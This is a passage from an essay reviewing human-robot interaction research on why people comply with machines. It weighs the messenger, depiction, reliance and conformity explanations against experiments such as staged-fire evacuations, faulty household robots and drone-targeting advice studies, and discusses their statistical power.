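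People may instead have worked more slowly because Pepper was new to them and they kept glancing at it, just as those who met Pearl in person seem to have been distracted from its advice. If so, the difference should shrink after a few days of working with the robot, whereas people who were slow because they were reluctant to obey it would have no reason to speed up. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single session.

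## Whether people are obeying the humans behind the machine

Everyone who renamed files for a robot knew that a university had put it there. They may have carried on for the researchers' sake and treated the robot as a device for passing on the researchers' instructions. If so, the experiments that put robots in charge partly measured obedience to the researchers.

The computer scientist Paul Dourish raised a similar suspicion in a review of *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and televisions as social beings. When Dourish crumples up a newspaper because an article annoys him, he is presumably annoyed with the writer, and he doesn't think he is treating the newspaper as a social being. Someone who snaps at a computer may likewise be angry with its programmer.

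Applied to compliance, the suspicion becomes an argument:

1. People know that somebody made the machine and put it to work.
2. They accept that those people are entitled to ask things of them.
3. They assume that whatever the machine asks for is what those people want.
4. So when they do what it asks, they are complying with those people, and the machine is only a messenger.

This is the relayed-intent explanation with its assumptions stated, and it describes a parking meter well. Drivers know that the council installed the meter and accept that the council may charge for parking, so when they pay, they are obeying the council rather than the meter.

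With a robot, all three assumptions could be true without explaining why anyone complied. A participant might know that the researchers want more data, accept that they are entitled to ask for it, and stay only because it feels rude to walk out while the robot is still talking. For the argument to work, people must also comply because of what they believe about the makers.

### Knowing about the makers without thinking of them

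Few people doubt that a robot is a product. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote in an online forum that they cared about it as a pal, yet three-quarters of their posts contained words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy".

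But an owner can know that Sony made the dog without thinking about Sony while playing with it. Solomon and Wash (2014), in *Human-What Interaction?*, point out that anyone using an internet-connected device deals with many parties at once, including the hardware, the browser, the engineers, the company and the advertisers. They argue that people can attend to only a few of these at a time. On this view, source orientation can shift from moment to moment, and a participant could know all about the researchers while thinking only of the robot.

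Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people normally have the programmer in mind. In their first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded significantly differently. In a second study, the researchers replaced the programmer with a person elsewhere on the network, and the responses again differed.

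If telling half of a group of diners that a chef made their soup changes how they respond to it, they weren't all thinking of the chef already. Similarly, any difference between responses to a "computer" and to a "programmer", in either direction, shows that the two were not the same thing to participants. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself as an independent source of information.

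The result rules out only the strong claim that people always have the programmer fully in mind. People told they are dealing with the programmers may imagine the programmers reading every answer, which is more vivid than just being aware that somebody wrote the software. People in the computer group could have had that vaguer awareness all along.

The studies also didn't test obedience, only the social rules and expectations that people apply while working on a computer. A participant could be polite to the robot and still stay at the desk because of the researchers, not because the robot insisted.

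Two other experiments with the same basic design looked at behaviour closer to compliance. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies. Some thought they were talking to a program, and others to a person in the next room. *Social Computing* cites the study as evidence that people do significantly more to build a relationship when the other party is clearly human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave people a mock job interview and told them the interviewer was either a human or an artificially intelligent computer. People were more deferential towards the supposed human.

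If the people talking to a "computer" had been thinking of a human behind it, they should have been about as deferential as the others. They weren't, so that human apparently had little influence on them. But a person in the next room can take offence immediately, while a programmer who finished the software years ago can't. The experiments therefore show that people care about a live human at the other end, but don't establish how much they care about an absent one.

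In the Manitoba study, believing that a person was controlling the robot made no detectable difference to obedience. This isn't strong evidence against the messenger argument, because participants in both groups knew that researchers were running the session and wanted the files renamed. Both groups could have been obeying the researchers, whoever they thought was controlling the robot.

### A character who works for somebody

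Perhaps people can respond to both the machine and its makers at once. *Social Computing* defines a social agent as something that represents a person or group in an interaction, and argues that it is reasonable to react socially to an installation program if there are people behind it. Clark and Fischer develop this idea much more fully.

In "Social robots as depictions of social agents", Clark and Fischer try to explain why people chat with robots they know to be machines. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can see a piece of marble, a statue, or a young man about to fight Goliath. Someone looking at a robot can similarly see machinery, a figure built to resemble somebody, or the character it portrays.

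People can switch quickly between treating a robot as a social partner and treating it as a machine. Clark and Fischer describe a robot that brings water to three Danes. One of them takes a glass and answers its "Cheers!" in English, then turns to her friends and speaks Danish in front of it, which would be rude if the waiter were human.

Clark and Fischer also distinguish principals from self-agents and rep-agents. A self-agent acts on their own authority and is fully responsible for what they do, whereas a rep-agent (an agent representing a principal) acts on the principal's authority. For example, Susan is a self-agent at home but a rep-agent when she serves customers at Goldberg's Bakery, which is her principal. If she cheats a customer, the customer will blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible.

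They suggest that people see most social robots as rep-agents, meaning agents that act on behalf of others. A student whose robot maths tutor makes mistakes may blame the tutor but will hold the school or the robotics company responsible. If Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, dented someone's car, the driver would seek damages from the people responsible for the robot.

This account is compatible with what Sundar and Nass found. A person may respond to the character during the conversation and still know whom to complain to afterwards. But holding someone responsible is different from obeying them. When a bus driver tells passengers to move down the bus, they move because the driver said so, and they may not think of the bus company until there is an accident.

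A rep-agent is also closer to a deputy than to a messenger. Susan can tell customers to queue on the left even if Mr Goldberg has never thought about queues, because the bakery has put her in charge of the counter. So if people see robots as rep-agents, that supports the idea that robots have delegated authority at least as much as the idea that they relay someone's intent.

Clark and Fischer concede that a robot's principals can be hard to identify, because the controls are hidden. An audience can usually work out who is moving a puppet, but with a robot, some people may think of programmers and manufacturers, and others may have no idea who is responsible. Some suspect that a person nearby is secretly operating the robot, which is often true in experiments.

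It is hard to accept that people are entitled to give orders without knowing who they are. The argument that people obey a machine as a messenger for the humans behind it is therefore more plausible in a laboratory than outside one. A participant at a university knows roughly who is behind the instructions and what they want. Someone who meets a large robot blocking a doorway, as in Agrawal and Williams's experiment, may know that somebody must have sent it but not whether that was building security or a student researcher.

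### Do people treat the robot as real?

Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, reject the comparison with puppets. They think people treat a robot in the room as a real social being, regardless of what they would say about it in a questionnaire. Similarly, visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor, but they scream anyway when it chases them.

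Eng and colleagues argue that if people saw robots only as depictions, they would have no trouble switching them off. Their main example is the robot cat that begged not to be switched off. People pleaded with it in turn, and one said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

But everyone in Bartneck's analysis did switch the robot off. The apology also fits Clark and Fischer's account quite well. Someone who says they "have to" do something is pointing to an obligation that comes from elsewhere, here presumably from the experimenter, whom these people were obeying even as they talked to the robot.

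Eng and colleagues cite better evidence from a study by Yam and others, in which people who got negative feedback from a robot supervisor acted more spitefully towards it when it was more human-like. Eng and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to retaliate against a depiction. If people saw the robot purely as the company's messenger, its looks shouldn't have affected how spiteful they were. But people also blame messengers, as when they shout at parking wardens despite knowing that someone else sets the fines.

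The philosophers Blatter and Weber-Guskar, in a commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article, object that feelings about fiction seldom lead to action. Nobody in the audience climbs on stage to save Polonius from Hamlet. But some people's feelings about robots do seem to move them to act, as feelings about real beings would. Some of Horstmann's participants, for example, left a pleading robot on because they felt sorry for it.

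Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that feelings about fiction do sometimes affect behaviour. Clark, for example, shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. Clark and Fischer add that it is a mistake to talk of "mere" depictions, since nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction, and people still become absorbed in the story.

This is a fair answer to the haunted house example. A visitor who screams at the werewolf still doesn't call the police, so people can be frightened by something they know is a performance. But Clark and Fischer also argue that anyone who says people see a robot as a real agent is admitting that it isn't one. That point is less helpful, because their critics had already agreed that robots aren't human and were making a claim about how people behave.

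In another commentary, Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson accept that people sometimes treat robots as depictions but doubt that they always do. They suggest, as an untested idea, that people may treat robots this way less as the robots seem to have more of a mind. If they are right, the messenger argument will become less plausible as machines become more capable, because people will think of the humans behind the machine less often.

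Bartneck, also responding to the original article, complains that the theory has too many parts and doesn't say precisely how they are related, so nobody can test it properly. Clark and Fischer answer that it fits the data and explains things that its rivals don't, but they don't propose an experiment that could prove them wrong. It isn't hard to think of one for compliance. If people treat a robot as somebody's representative, changing whom it represents should change how many people comply, even if the robot stays the same.

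### Naming the person who sent the robot

Weerawardhana and colleagues tried a simple version of this in one of three pilot studies of brief encounters with unfamiliar robots. All three studies used the same three requests. In one scenario, a fire alarm is sounding and a robot tells the person to follow it to the assembly point. In another, a robot asks for a driving licence or other identification and tells the person to put it on the robot's back. In the last, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable immediately.

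The researchers asked 50 people online whether they would comply with the robot. They then asked whether they would comply if they knew that a specialist (a fire marshal, security guard or maintenance officer) had deployed it.

| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot out of the building | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 26% | 38% |
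| Unplug the cleaning robot's cable | 32% | 44% |

Naming a sender raised agreement by 12 points, or six people out of 50, for each of the two requests that most people had refused. The researchers report that the assurance persuaded more than 20% of those who had first said no. The figures in the table work out to about 16% for the identification and 18% for the cable, unless some people who had first said yes also changed their minds.

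Even this modest rise may overstate the guard's effect. All the answers were hypothetical, and the same people were asked first whether they would comply, then whether they would comply if a security guard had sent the robot. Anyone asked both questions can guess that the guard is supposed to make a difference.

Most of those who refused also kept refusing, even though a security guard should have settled any doubt about whether someone entitled to ask was behind the robot. They evidently had other worries, such as what would happen to their licence.

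People also rated how far different facts about the sender would persuade or reassure them, on a scale from 1 to 5. For all three requests, an organisation that specialised in the task had the highest average rating, followed by one with a good reputation, and a non-profit organisation came last. For the fire, the specialist organisation averaged 4.40 and the non-profit one 3.26. People seem to have cared more about the sender's competence with fires than about its good intentions. This could be respect for a fire marshal's position, or reliance on a marshal's knowledge of how to get out.

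Some participants were suspicious of the assurance. One said it would increase their confidence, but that "the robot could be lying". A human messenger could lie too, which is why police officers carry identification. Participants said they would have been more willing to comply if they had known in advance, from a sign or an email, that robots worked in the building. They could then have checked the robot's authority without relying on its word.

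In another pilot, 50 people rated six ways for the robot to back up its request, including a statistic, a colleague's example and simply repeating the instruction. Repetition got the top rating most often for the fire (12 people) and the cable (14 people). For the identification check, only 5 people gave repetition the top rating, while 15 gave it to background information explaining how people had been selected. This suggests that people asked for something personal want to know what the humans behind the robot are doing, though the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that preferences depended on the scenario.

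The remaining pilot seems to count against the messenger argument, because it changed only the messenger. Forty-six people at a university watched videos of two robots making the requests. One was TIAGo, which has a partly human shape, and the other was a small box on wheels. More people said they would follow TIAGo out of a fire (93% against 79% for the box), but fewer said they would give it their identification (25% against 38%) or unplug the cable for it (66% against 88%).

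If people had been thinking only of whoever sent the robots, it shouldn't have mattered which one turned up, although they may have used a robot's appearance to guess who sent it. One participant judged the makers this way, saying that the robot looked like "a proper robot", a professional one and not something from students. Others responded to the robot itself, and found the small one cute or thought that TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman.

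### Staying for the sake of the science

The messenger argument has so far rested on the assumption that people grant the humans behind the machine some right to ask, but they may only need to share those humans' goals. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue this about Milgram's experiments and call it engaged followership. (A different Haslam pooled Milgram's 21 versions.) They argue that participants who went to 450 volts had come to identify with the experimenter and his scientific project, and continued because they thought they were contributing to something worthwhile, not because they were submitting to orders.

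Part of the argument that people were not obeying orders comes from how they responded to the prods. One prod appealed to the science by telling people that the experiment required them to continue, while another was a plain order, telling them that they had no other choice. The plain order was the least effective prod, though it should have been the most effective if people were obeying orders. However, it also came last, when only the most reluctant people were left to hear it.

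Engaged followership fits the file-renaming study well. When the robot prodded participants to continue, it cited the researchers' need for data and the requirements of the experiment, and never mentioned its own rank. A participant could take the prods as reminders that the scientists still needed data. The Manitoba researchers suggested something similar, that the authority might have passed from the robot to a person.

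On this reading, participants could have a low opinion of the robot and still stay. It would also explain why people obeyed a box with flashing lights about as much as they obeyed a humanoid, since both represented the same research project.

But the human experimenter represented that project too, and more people stayed to the end for him than for the Nao. If people stayed only for the science, it shouldn't have mattered who asked them to. A defender of the messenger argument could reply that a robot is a less convincing representative, because researchers who badly needed the data would have come in person. That may be true, but it would still mean that the choice of messenger affects compliance.

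It is also unclear how many people could believe in a project that consists of changing files from .jpg to .png. Milgram's participants thought they were helping to find out how punishment affects memory, which sounds more important. Grzyb and colleagues have questioned whether even people giving shocks need a scientific purpose.

A better test would keep the robot but make clear that the researchers no longer wanted participants to stay. Just after the robot asked a participant to continue, the researchers would send a message saying that they had enough data and that the robot was programmed to keep asking regardless. If participants had been staying for the researchers, nearly all should leave at once. If some instead apologised to the robot and renamed another batch, that would be hard to explain without social presence.

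### Requests that nobody seems to have intended

The messenger argument also assumes that somebody wants what the machine is asking for. People seem quite willing to assume a purpose when no one has told them of one. In the pilot with the two robots, one participant assumed that the robot asking for identification was checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the office. The researchers suspect that people made up such explanations partly to justify a decision they wanted to make or had already made. If so, the belief about what the humans wanted followed the decision rather than causing it.

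Clark and Fischer go further and argue that people can't make sense of a robot without considering what its makers meant it to portray. This is probably true, but what the makers want people to understand can differ from what they want people to do. When the robot in Hungary said it was afraid of the dark, its makers wanted students to understand that it was pleading, but they had also told the students to switch it off. A student could understand the plea as intended and still have no reason to think the makers wanted the robot left on.

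People should be less likely to comply with a request that looks like a fault. Clark and Fischer think that people stay absorbed in a depiction until an inconsistency interrupts it, as when an actor forgets a line or the scenery falls over. When a machine seems to malfunction, people notice the machine instead of the character it depicts, so there is no longer a character to offend. A request from a malfunctioning machine is also poor evidence of what anybody wants.

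Yet some participants in Manitoba thought that the robot might be broken and carried on. Perhaps they stopped seeing it as a character only briefly, since people can switch between seeing a robot as a character and seeing it as a machine. Or perhaps they fell back on the task that the researchers had given them before the robot said anything odd. In that case, they were obeying the researchers without treating the robot as a messenger.

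The sender's identity seemed to reassure people less when they were asked to unplug the cable, which could easily have been a mistake, than when they were asked to hand over identification. Of those who refused to unplug the cable, 40% said that no kind of sender would persuade them at all. Of those who refused to hand over identification, 70% said that a specialist organisation would be at least fairly persuasive. People asked to unplug the cable may have doubted that the robot was right, while those asked for identification doubted who was asking. This explanation is tentative, because the sender made the same 12-point difference to both requests when Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people whether they would comply.

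A machine that is working properly can also make a clear request that nobody intended. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot asks a porter to open the door to a ward that closed that morning because of an infection. The robot's designers wanted it to ask for doors to be opened, but nobody foresaw that it would ask for this one. The porter has some reason to open the door if they see the robot as the hospital's deputy for deliveries, but good reason not to if they see it as passing on the hospital's wishes, because the hospital plainly wants the door shut.

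Geitung's virtual warehouse study comes closest to this case, because the robot asked people to break the rules of the task. But people could have assumed that the researchers had planned the request. Researchers plan almost every strange request in a laboratory, so an experiment can hardly remove participants' suspicion that the humans behind the machine want them to comply.

The assumption is weaker outside the laboratory, especially when a machine composes its own requests. A researcher had chosen every line that the robot in Hungary spoke. But when an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder, its developers may never have anticipated that request. They intended it to ask for permission in general, which tells the operator very little about whether anybody wants the folder deleted.

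## Following a machine because it seems to know better

An operator who does not know whether anyone wants a folder deleted may still approve an AI agent's request to delete it, assuming the agent has looked inside and found nothing worth keeping. Other operators approve such requests from habit, but this one is relying on the agent to be right.

Reliance is an alternative to presence and position as an explanation for compliance, because people can rely on a machine that has neither. It doesn't explain every case. Haring's coaches, for example, kept asking for more practice after admitting that participants had done enough, which hardly suggests expertise. But reliance is the obvious explanation when a person is lost and a machine seems to know the way.

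### A robot guide in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. The volunteers, mostly college students, first followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and half the participants in the main experiment saw it navigate badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led people into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

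While each participant completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

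This is weak evidence of blind obedience, because the robot was pointing to a real exit and its earlier mistakes had caused no more than a short detour. Only 13 people had seen those mistakes. Even if bad navigation normally put off one person in ten, all 13 would still follow the robot about a quarter of the time.

The researchers then tested worse failures on another 16 people, split between several versions of the experiment. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. People still followed it in the emergency. Neither reliance nor delegated authority easily explains this, because the experimenter's remark should have weakened both. But the robot was lit up and pointing when participants next saw it, so they may have thought somebody had fixed it.

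In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in and no visible exit. Some people tried to follow the robot's directions, and most did not leave by the way they had come in. That majority may include people who stood and waited for help, so the result doesn't show that most people were willing to enter the dark room.

Several things about the staged fire could have led people to follow the robot, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

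- The label suggested that somebody had built the robot for emergencies. Several participants later mentioned the sign, which lit up during the evacuation, and said it made the robot seem more legitimate. It could have worked as evidence of expertise or as a badge of office, like a fire warden's armband.
- The alarm gave the robot a new job. Someone who thought it was bad at finding meeting rooms could still expect it to know where the fire was.
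- The experimenter had asked people to follow the robot at the start, which lent it some authority. Participants could also assume that a university wouldn't let a robot lead them into real danger.
- The lack of time made it harder to weigh the robot's record against the exit signs, and its arms offered an immediate answer.

Georgia Tech Research Institute reports two explanations from the researchers. One is that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. The other, from Alan Wagner, is that people seem to believe such robots know more about the world than they really do. Including participants who had worked in the building for years could have helped distinguish between these explanations. They would have had little need for the robot's knowledge, so if they had followed the robot as readily as the visitors did, its authority would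 be the better explanation.

### Choosing a guide in a maze

A robot guide's mistakes mattered more in an online experiment. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes and to decide before each one whether to use a robot. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The robot never asked anyone to follow it, so the choice to use it again is close to a pure measure of reliance.

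In one experiment, 106 people were offered a dollar bonus that began to shrink if they took more than 30 seconds to get out. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed them, 42 chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 whose robot had done well. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only 24 of the 60 said they still trusted the robot. Some of the others had good reasons to choose it again. Of the 42 who did, 15 were curious and six hadn't noticed that it had failed.

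In the other experiment, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape from a building in a simulated emergency. This time, about half of the people whose robot had failed stopped using it, compared with one of 30 whose robot had done well. People seem to have cared more about the robot's record when the aim was to survive, even though the danger was simulated and the first experiment had offered a real dollar.

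Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a later simulation that was closer to the staged fire. A robot guided people to a virtual meeting room, then offered to lead them out when an emergency began. If the robot had made no mistakes, 75% of people followed it, compared with 60% if it had. When a crowd was running the other way, those figures fell to 45% and less than 12%. A robot's mistakes seem to matter most when people have another source of advice.

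None of these simulations came close to the unanimity of the staged fire. The physical robot, the smoke or the experimenter's request to follow the robot may explain the difference. Wagner notes that his laboratory has checked its simulations against physical experiments, with mixed results.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

Reliance is a less plausible explanation for compliance when a machine asks for something that makes no sense. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether people would carry out unusual requests from a robot that had just made mistakes. The same team describes the set-up in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015). Forty people each visited a house in Hertfordshire alone, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robotic assistant received them. The robot worked properly for some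 participants, but for others it sometimes moved in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong selection.

The robot then asked the participant to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one, but they did what it asked about as often.

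If people had complied because they thought the robot was right, compliance should have fallen along with trust. With only 40 participants, a modest drop could have gone undetected. But 27 of the 40 poured the juice into the plant, and it is hard to imagine that any of them thought the robot had special knowledge of what the plant needed.

When the researchers asked people to explain themselves, 26 gave answers that amounted to following instructions without thinking, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, so some of the compliance probably came from believing that the robot was passing on a person's wishes. One participant said they would expect a robot "to always give me the right answer", so at least this person was relying on the robot itself, despite its odd requests.

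Salem and colleagues found, however, that compliance depended on the nature of the task, such as whether its effects could be undone. A person can retrieve letters from a bin but not orange juice from soil. Reliance could explain this, since someone who is only fairly sure that a machine is right risks less by following it when a mistake is easy to reverse. But authority could explain it too, since people also hesitate when a boss orders something irreversible. The requests also differed in how strange and intrusive they were, so reversibility may not have been the only reason compliance varied.

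The difference casts doubt on the idea that people followed instructions without thinking, because someone doing that wouldn't notice which ones they could undo.

### Believing a group and giving in to it

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that lead people to conform. Under informational influence, people follow others because they are unsure of their own answer, as when a tourist follows a crowd out of a station because it probably knows the way. Normative influence makes people give in to what others expect of them, as when a guest claims to like the soup because everyone else praised it.

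Informational influence from machines is close to reliance, while normative influence depends more on social presence.

Solomon Asch's line experiments in the 1950s mostly tested normative influence, the pressure to fit in with a group. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. People working alone got this right 99% of the time, but when a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer first, participants went along with it in 37% of the rounds. The task was easy enough that they hardly needed the group's help, so most of them were probably giving in to the pressure.

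In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues used a task with no obvious answer. Thirty people played a game with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In every round, participants heard a word, such as "irony", and picked the best match from six whimsical pictures. Half of the participants then saw how many players had chosen each picture. Everyone could change their answer before hearing the correct one.

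In six of the 20 rounds, the robots all disagreed with the participant. People who could see this switched to the robots' answer 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who couldn't. But in one of these rounds, the word was "control" and every participant picked a hand holding a tornado. Nobody switched in that round, apparently because they felt sure of their answer.

Participants' explanations also suggest informational influence. Of those who saw the robots' choices, 69% said they had switched because the robots seemed clever or because a group was more likely to be right, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. Such explanations aren't very reliable, though. A third of the people who hadn't seen the robots' first choices also said they had changed answers because of the robots. And when asked directly about pressure, people who reported feeling more of it had switched more often.

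Later that year, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used Asch's line-judging task again in *Children conform, adults resist*. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to a group of robots, while children aged 7 to 9 conformed to the robots. Together with the picture game, this suggests that adults use robots' answers when they are unsure but don't much mind disagreeing with them.

Other results complicate this. In *Asch Meets HRI*, Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023) describe a follow-up to Vollmer's study in which adults did tend to conform when there was only one robot. In an online version with 119 people and seven robots, about half the participants didn't conform, compared with about a quarter of Asch's. Conformity fell in the second half of the session, perhaps because people noticed that the robots kept getting easy questions wrong. After a larger picture-game study with 63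 people, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots exert both kinds of influence.

Software without a body can produce conformity too. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating in a text chat with an AI that tried to persuade them. For some participants, a second AI joined the chat and was sceptical at first. When the second AI was persuaded, participants' own attitudes shifted more, and they shifted most when it had first chatted with them about exercise, sleep or cleaning. That earlier chat gave people no evidence that the second AI knew anything about food, but it could have made them readier to agree with it for social reasons, which looks more like normative influence.

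### Disagreement at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would defer to a robot that gave random advice. Participants played a drone operator and saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

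In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their judgement in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their own to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three virtual machines.

| Machine | Judgements reversed when it disagreed |
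|---|---|
| Humanoid with speech, gestures and facial expressions | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera and the same speech | 68.9% |
| Same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

The two conversational machines had slightly more influence than the one with the text box, and a human shape added none. If conversation increased social presence, that increase added three or four points of influence. The machine with the text box had most of the same influence without conversation, although it had also introduced the task aloud.

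People who thought the robot was more intelligent reversed their judgements more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and weren't only deferring to authority. Participants rated the robot's intelligence only after the task, so following it may have raised the ratings. But the robot held no position of authority, and it had explicitly left the decision to the participant.

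These participants were more reasonable than they sound. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they couldn't check the robot's record. Someone who thinks they are guessing should expect even a perfect partner to disagree with them about half the time, which is how often the robot did. Their main mistake was to underrate themselves. In the second experiment, they rated their own ability at the task 2.85 out of 5 and the robot's 3.78.

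Some of that confidence in the robot must have come from people's existing beliefs about AI. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with a positive view of AI may be more likely to be misled by it.

### What happens when people see the errors

Reliance should weaken once people have seen a machine make mistakes, whereas obedience may not.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews research finding that people who learn the right answer after each decision are more willing to trust an accurate machine than an inaccurate one. The results of experiments with robots are less consistent.

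| Experiment | Followed the robot after errors | Followed it without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues, maze for a bonus | 70% | 83% |
| Robinette and colleagues, maze as an emergency | About 50% | 97% |
| Wagner, simulated evacuation with no crowd | 60% | 75% |
| Salomons and colleagues, next disagreement after switching to the robots' answer | 29% | 55% |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged fire | 100% | 100% |
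| Salem and colleagues, odd requests | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Errors made no visible difference in the last two experiments, where the robots had some delegated authority. An experimenter had asked people to follow the guide, and the house robot was the absent friend's assistant. The robots in the mazes and the picture game had no such authority, and people could treat them as sources of information. One would expect this pattern if authority makes people more willing to follow a machine despite its mistakes.

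A physical body doesn't explain the pattern so well. The robots in the picture game were in the room, and people still stopped following them after the robots had been wrong. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from only 15 people, who switched to the robots' answer about 26 times in total.

Finding no drop is also weaker evidence than finding one. People may miss an error, as some did in the maze, or think it has no bearing on the next request. A drop isn't conclusive either, because enough mistakes can undermine authority too.

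A better test would leave the machine in charge but show people that its instruction was wrong. In the staged fire, somebody could come out of the dark room and report that there was no exit, while the robot kept pointing towards the room. People who had been relying on the robot's knowledge should then turn back, so anyone who believed the report and still went in would be following the robot for some other reason.

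## What the experiments can and cannot separate

Much of the evidence about why people comply with machines comes from experiments in which researchers looked for a difference and didn't find one. People practised about as long for a Nao as for a disguised Roomba, carried out a faulty robot's odd requests about as often as a working one's, and pressed as many shock buttons for a robot as for a professor. A result like this counts against an explanation only if the experiment would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter, and most of these experiments were too small to do so.

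### How much a null result rules out

In the shock experiment by Grzyb and colleagues, 18 of 20 people obeyed the robot to the end, and 18 of 20 obeyed the professor. The best estimate of the difference is zero, but the 95% interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, extends about 21 percentage points either way. That range includes the 12-point gap found in the Polish file-renaming study but not the 40-point gap found in Manitoba.

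The comparison also depends on the four people who refused. Science in Poland reports that one stopped at the seventh button and one at the ninth with the professor, while the other two stopped at the eighth with the robot. The remaining 36 pressed every button. Someone who would have stopped at 165 volts for the robot but gone on to 450 for the professor would count as fully obedient with either.

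The Manitoba comparison between robot bodies is weaker still. Geiskkovitch and colleagues write only that they "failed to find" an effect of embodiment. If about eight people worked under the disc-shaped robot and eight under the server, as the percentages suggest, the interval for the difference runs from 30 points worse for the server to 50 points better. An experiment this small might miss an effect of embodiment as large as the difference between the human experimenter and the Nao.

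Haring and colleagues ran a larger test of presence, with 30 people who had the coach in the room and 30 who had it on video. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if the true effect is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. With an effect of 0.7, the average person with the coach in the room would practice longer than about three-quarters of those with the coach on video. In Haring's data, a difference of that size is more than five and a half minutes of extra practice.

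The observed gap was about four minutes. If that is the true effect, a study of this size would give a significant result about half the time, so it isn't surprising that one analysis fell just short of the threshold and another just passed it. An 80% chance of detecting the same effect would require about 64 people in each group.

Combining small null results can make them informative. In Haring's first study, the interval for the difference between the Nao and the Roomba runs from nearly five minutes less practice for the Nao to about four and a half minutes more, which rules out very little. The cadets in the other study did the same task with the same two robots, so the two studies can be averaged. With more weight on the more precise study, the average is 97 seconds less practice for the Nao, with an interval from about four and a half minutes less to a minute and a quarter more. A human-like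 shape could still help slightly, but a large benefit looks unlikely, at least for two small robots with the same voice.

### Pooling the studies

Reviewers have combined many more experiments than that, although mostly not experiments on compliance.

*The benefit of being physically present* comes closest to testing whether people follow instructions, because some of the 33 experiments it covers measured persuasion. It found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and that people responded no differently to a real robot and a virtual character when both were on a screen. This suggests that people respond to having the robot nearby, and that knowing it physically exists somewhere adds little.

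However, the survey counted only the direction of each result, so a study of 20 people could count as much as a study of 200. Such a count can also make an effect look more consistent than it is if researchers are quicker to publish the results they expected. Persuasion is also broader than compliance with an unwelcome request, because it includes changing the minds of people who had no wish to resist.

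Other reviews address the question less directly. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017 to examine the hypothesis that a physical body has a measurable effect on the "performance and perception of social interactions". A robot could improve both without getting anyone to do something they would rather not do.

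*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 49 studies with 3,556 people to test the idea that people respond better to more human-like robots, until the robots become nearly human and put them off. The data were 131 evaluations of robots on standard questionnaires, so even a precise result would show only what people think of a robot, not whether they follow its instructions.

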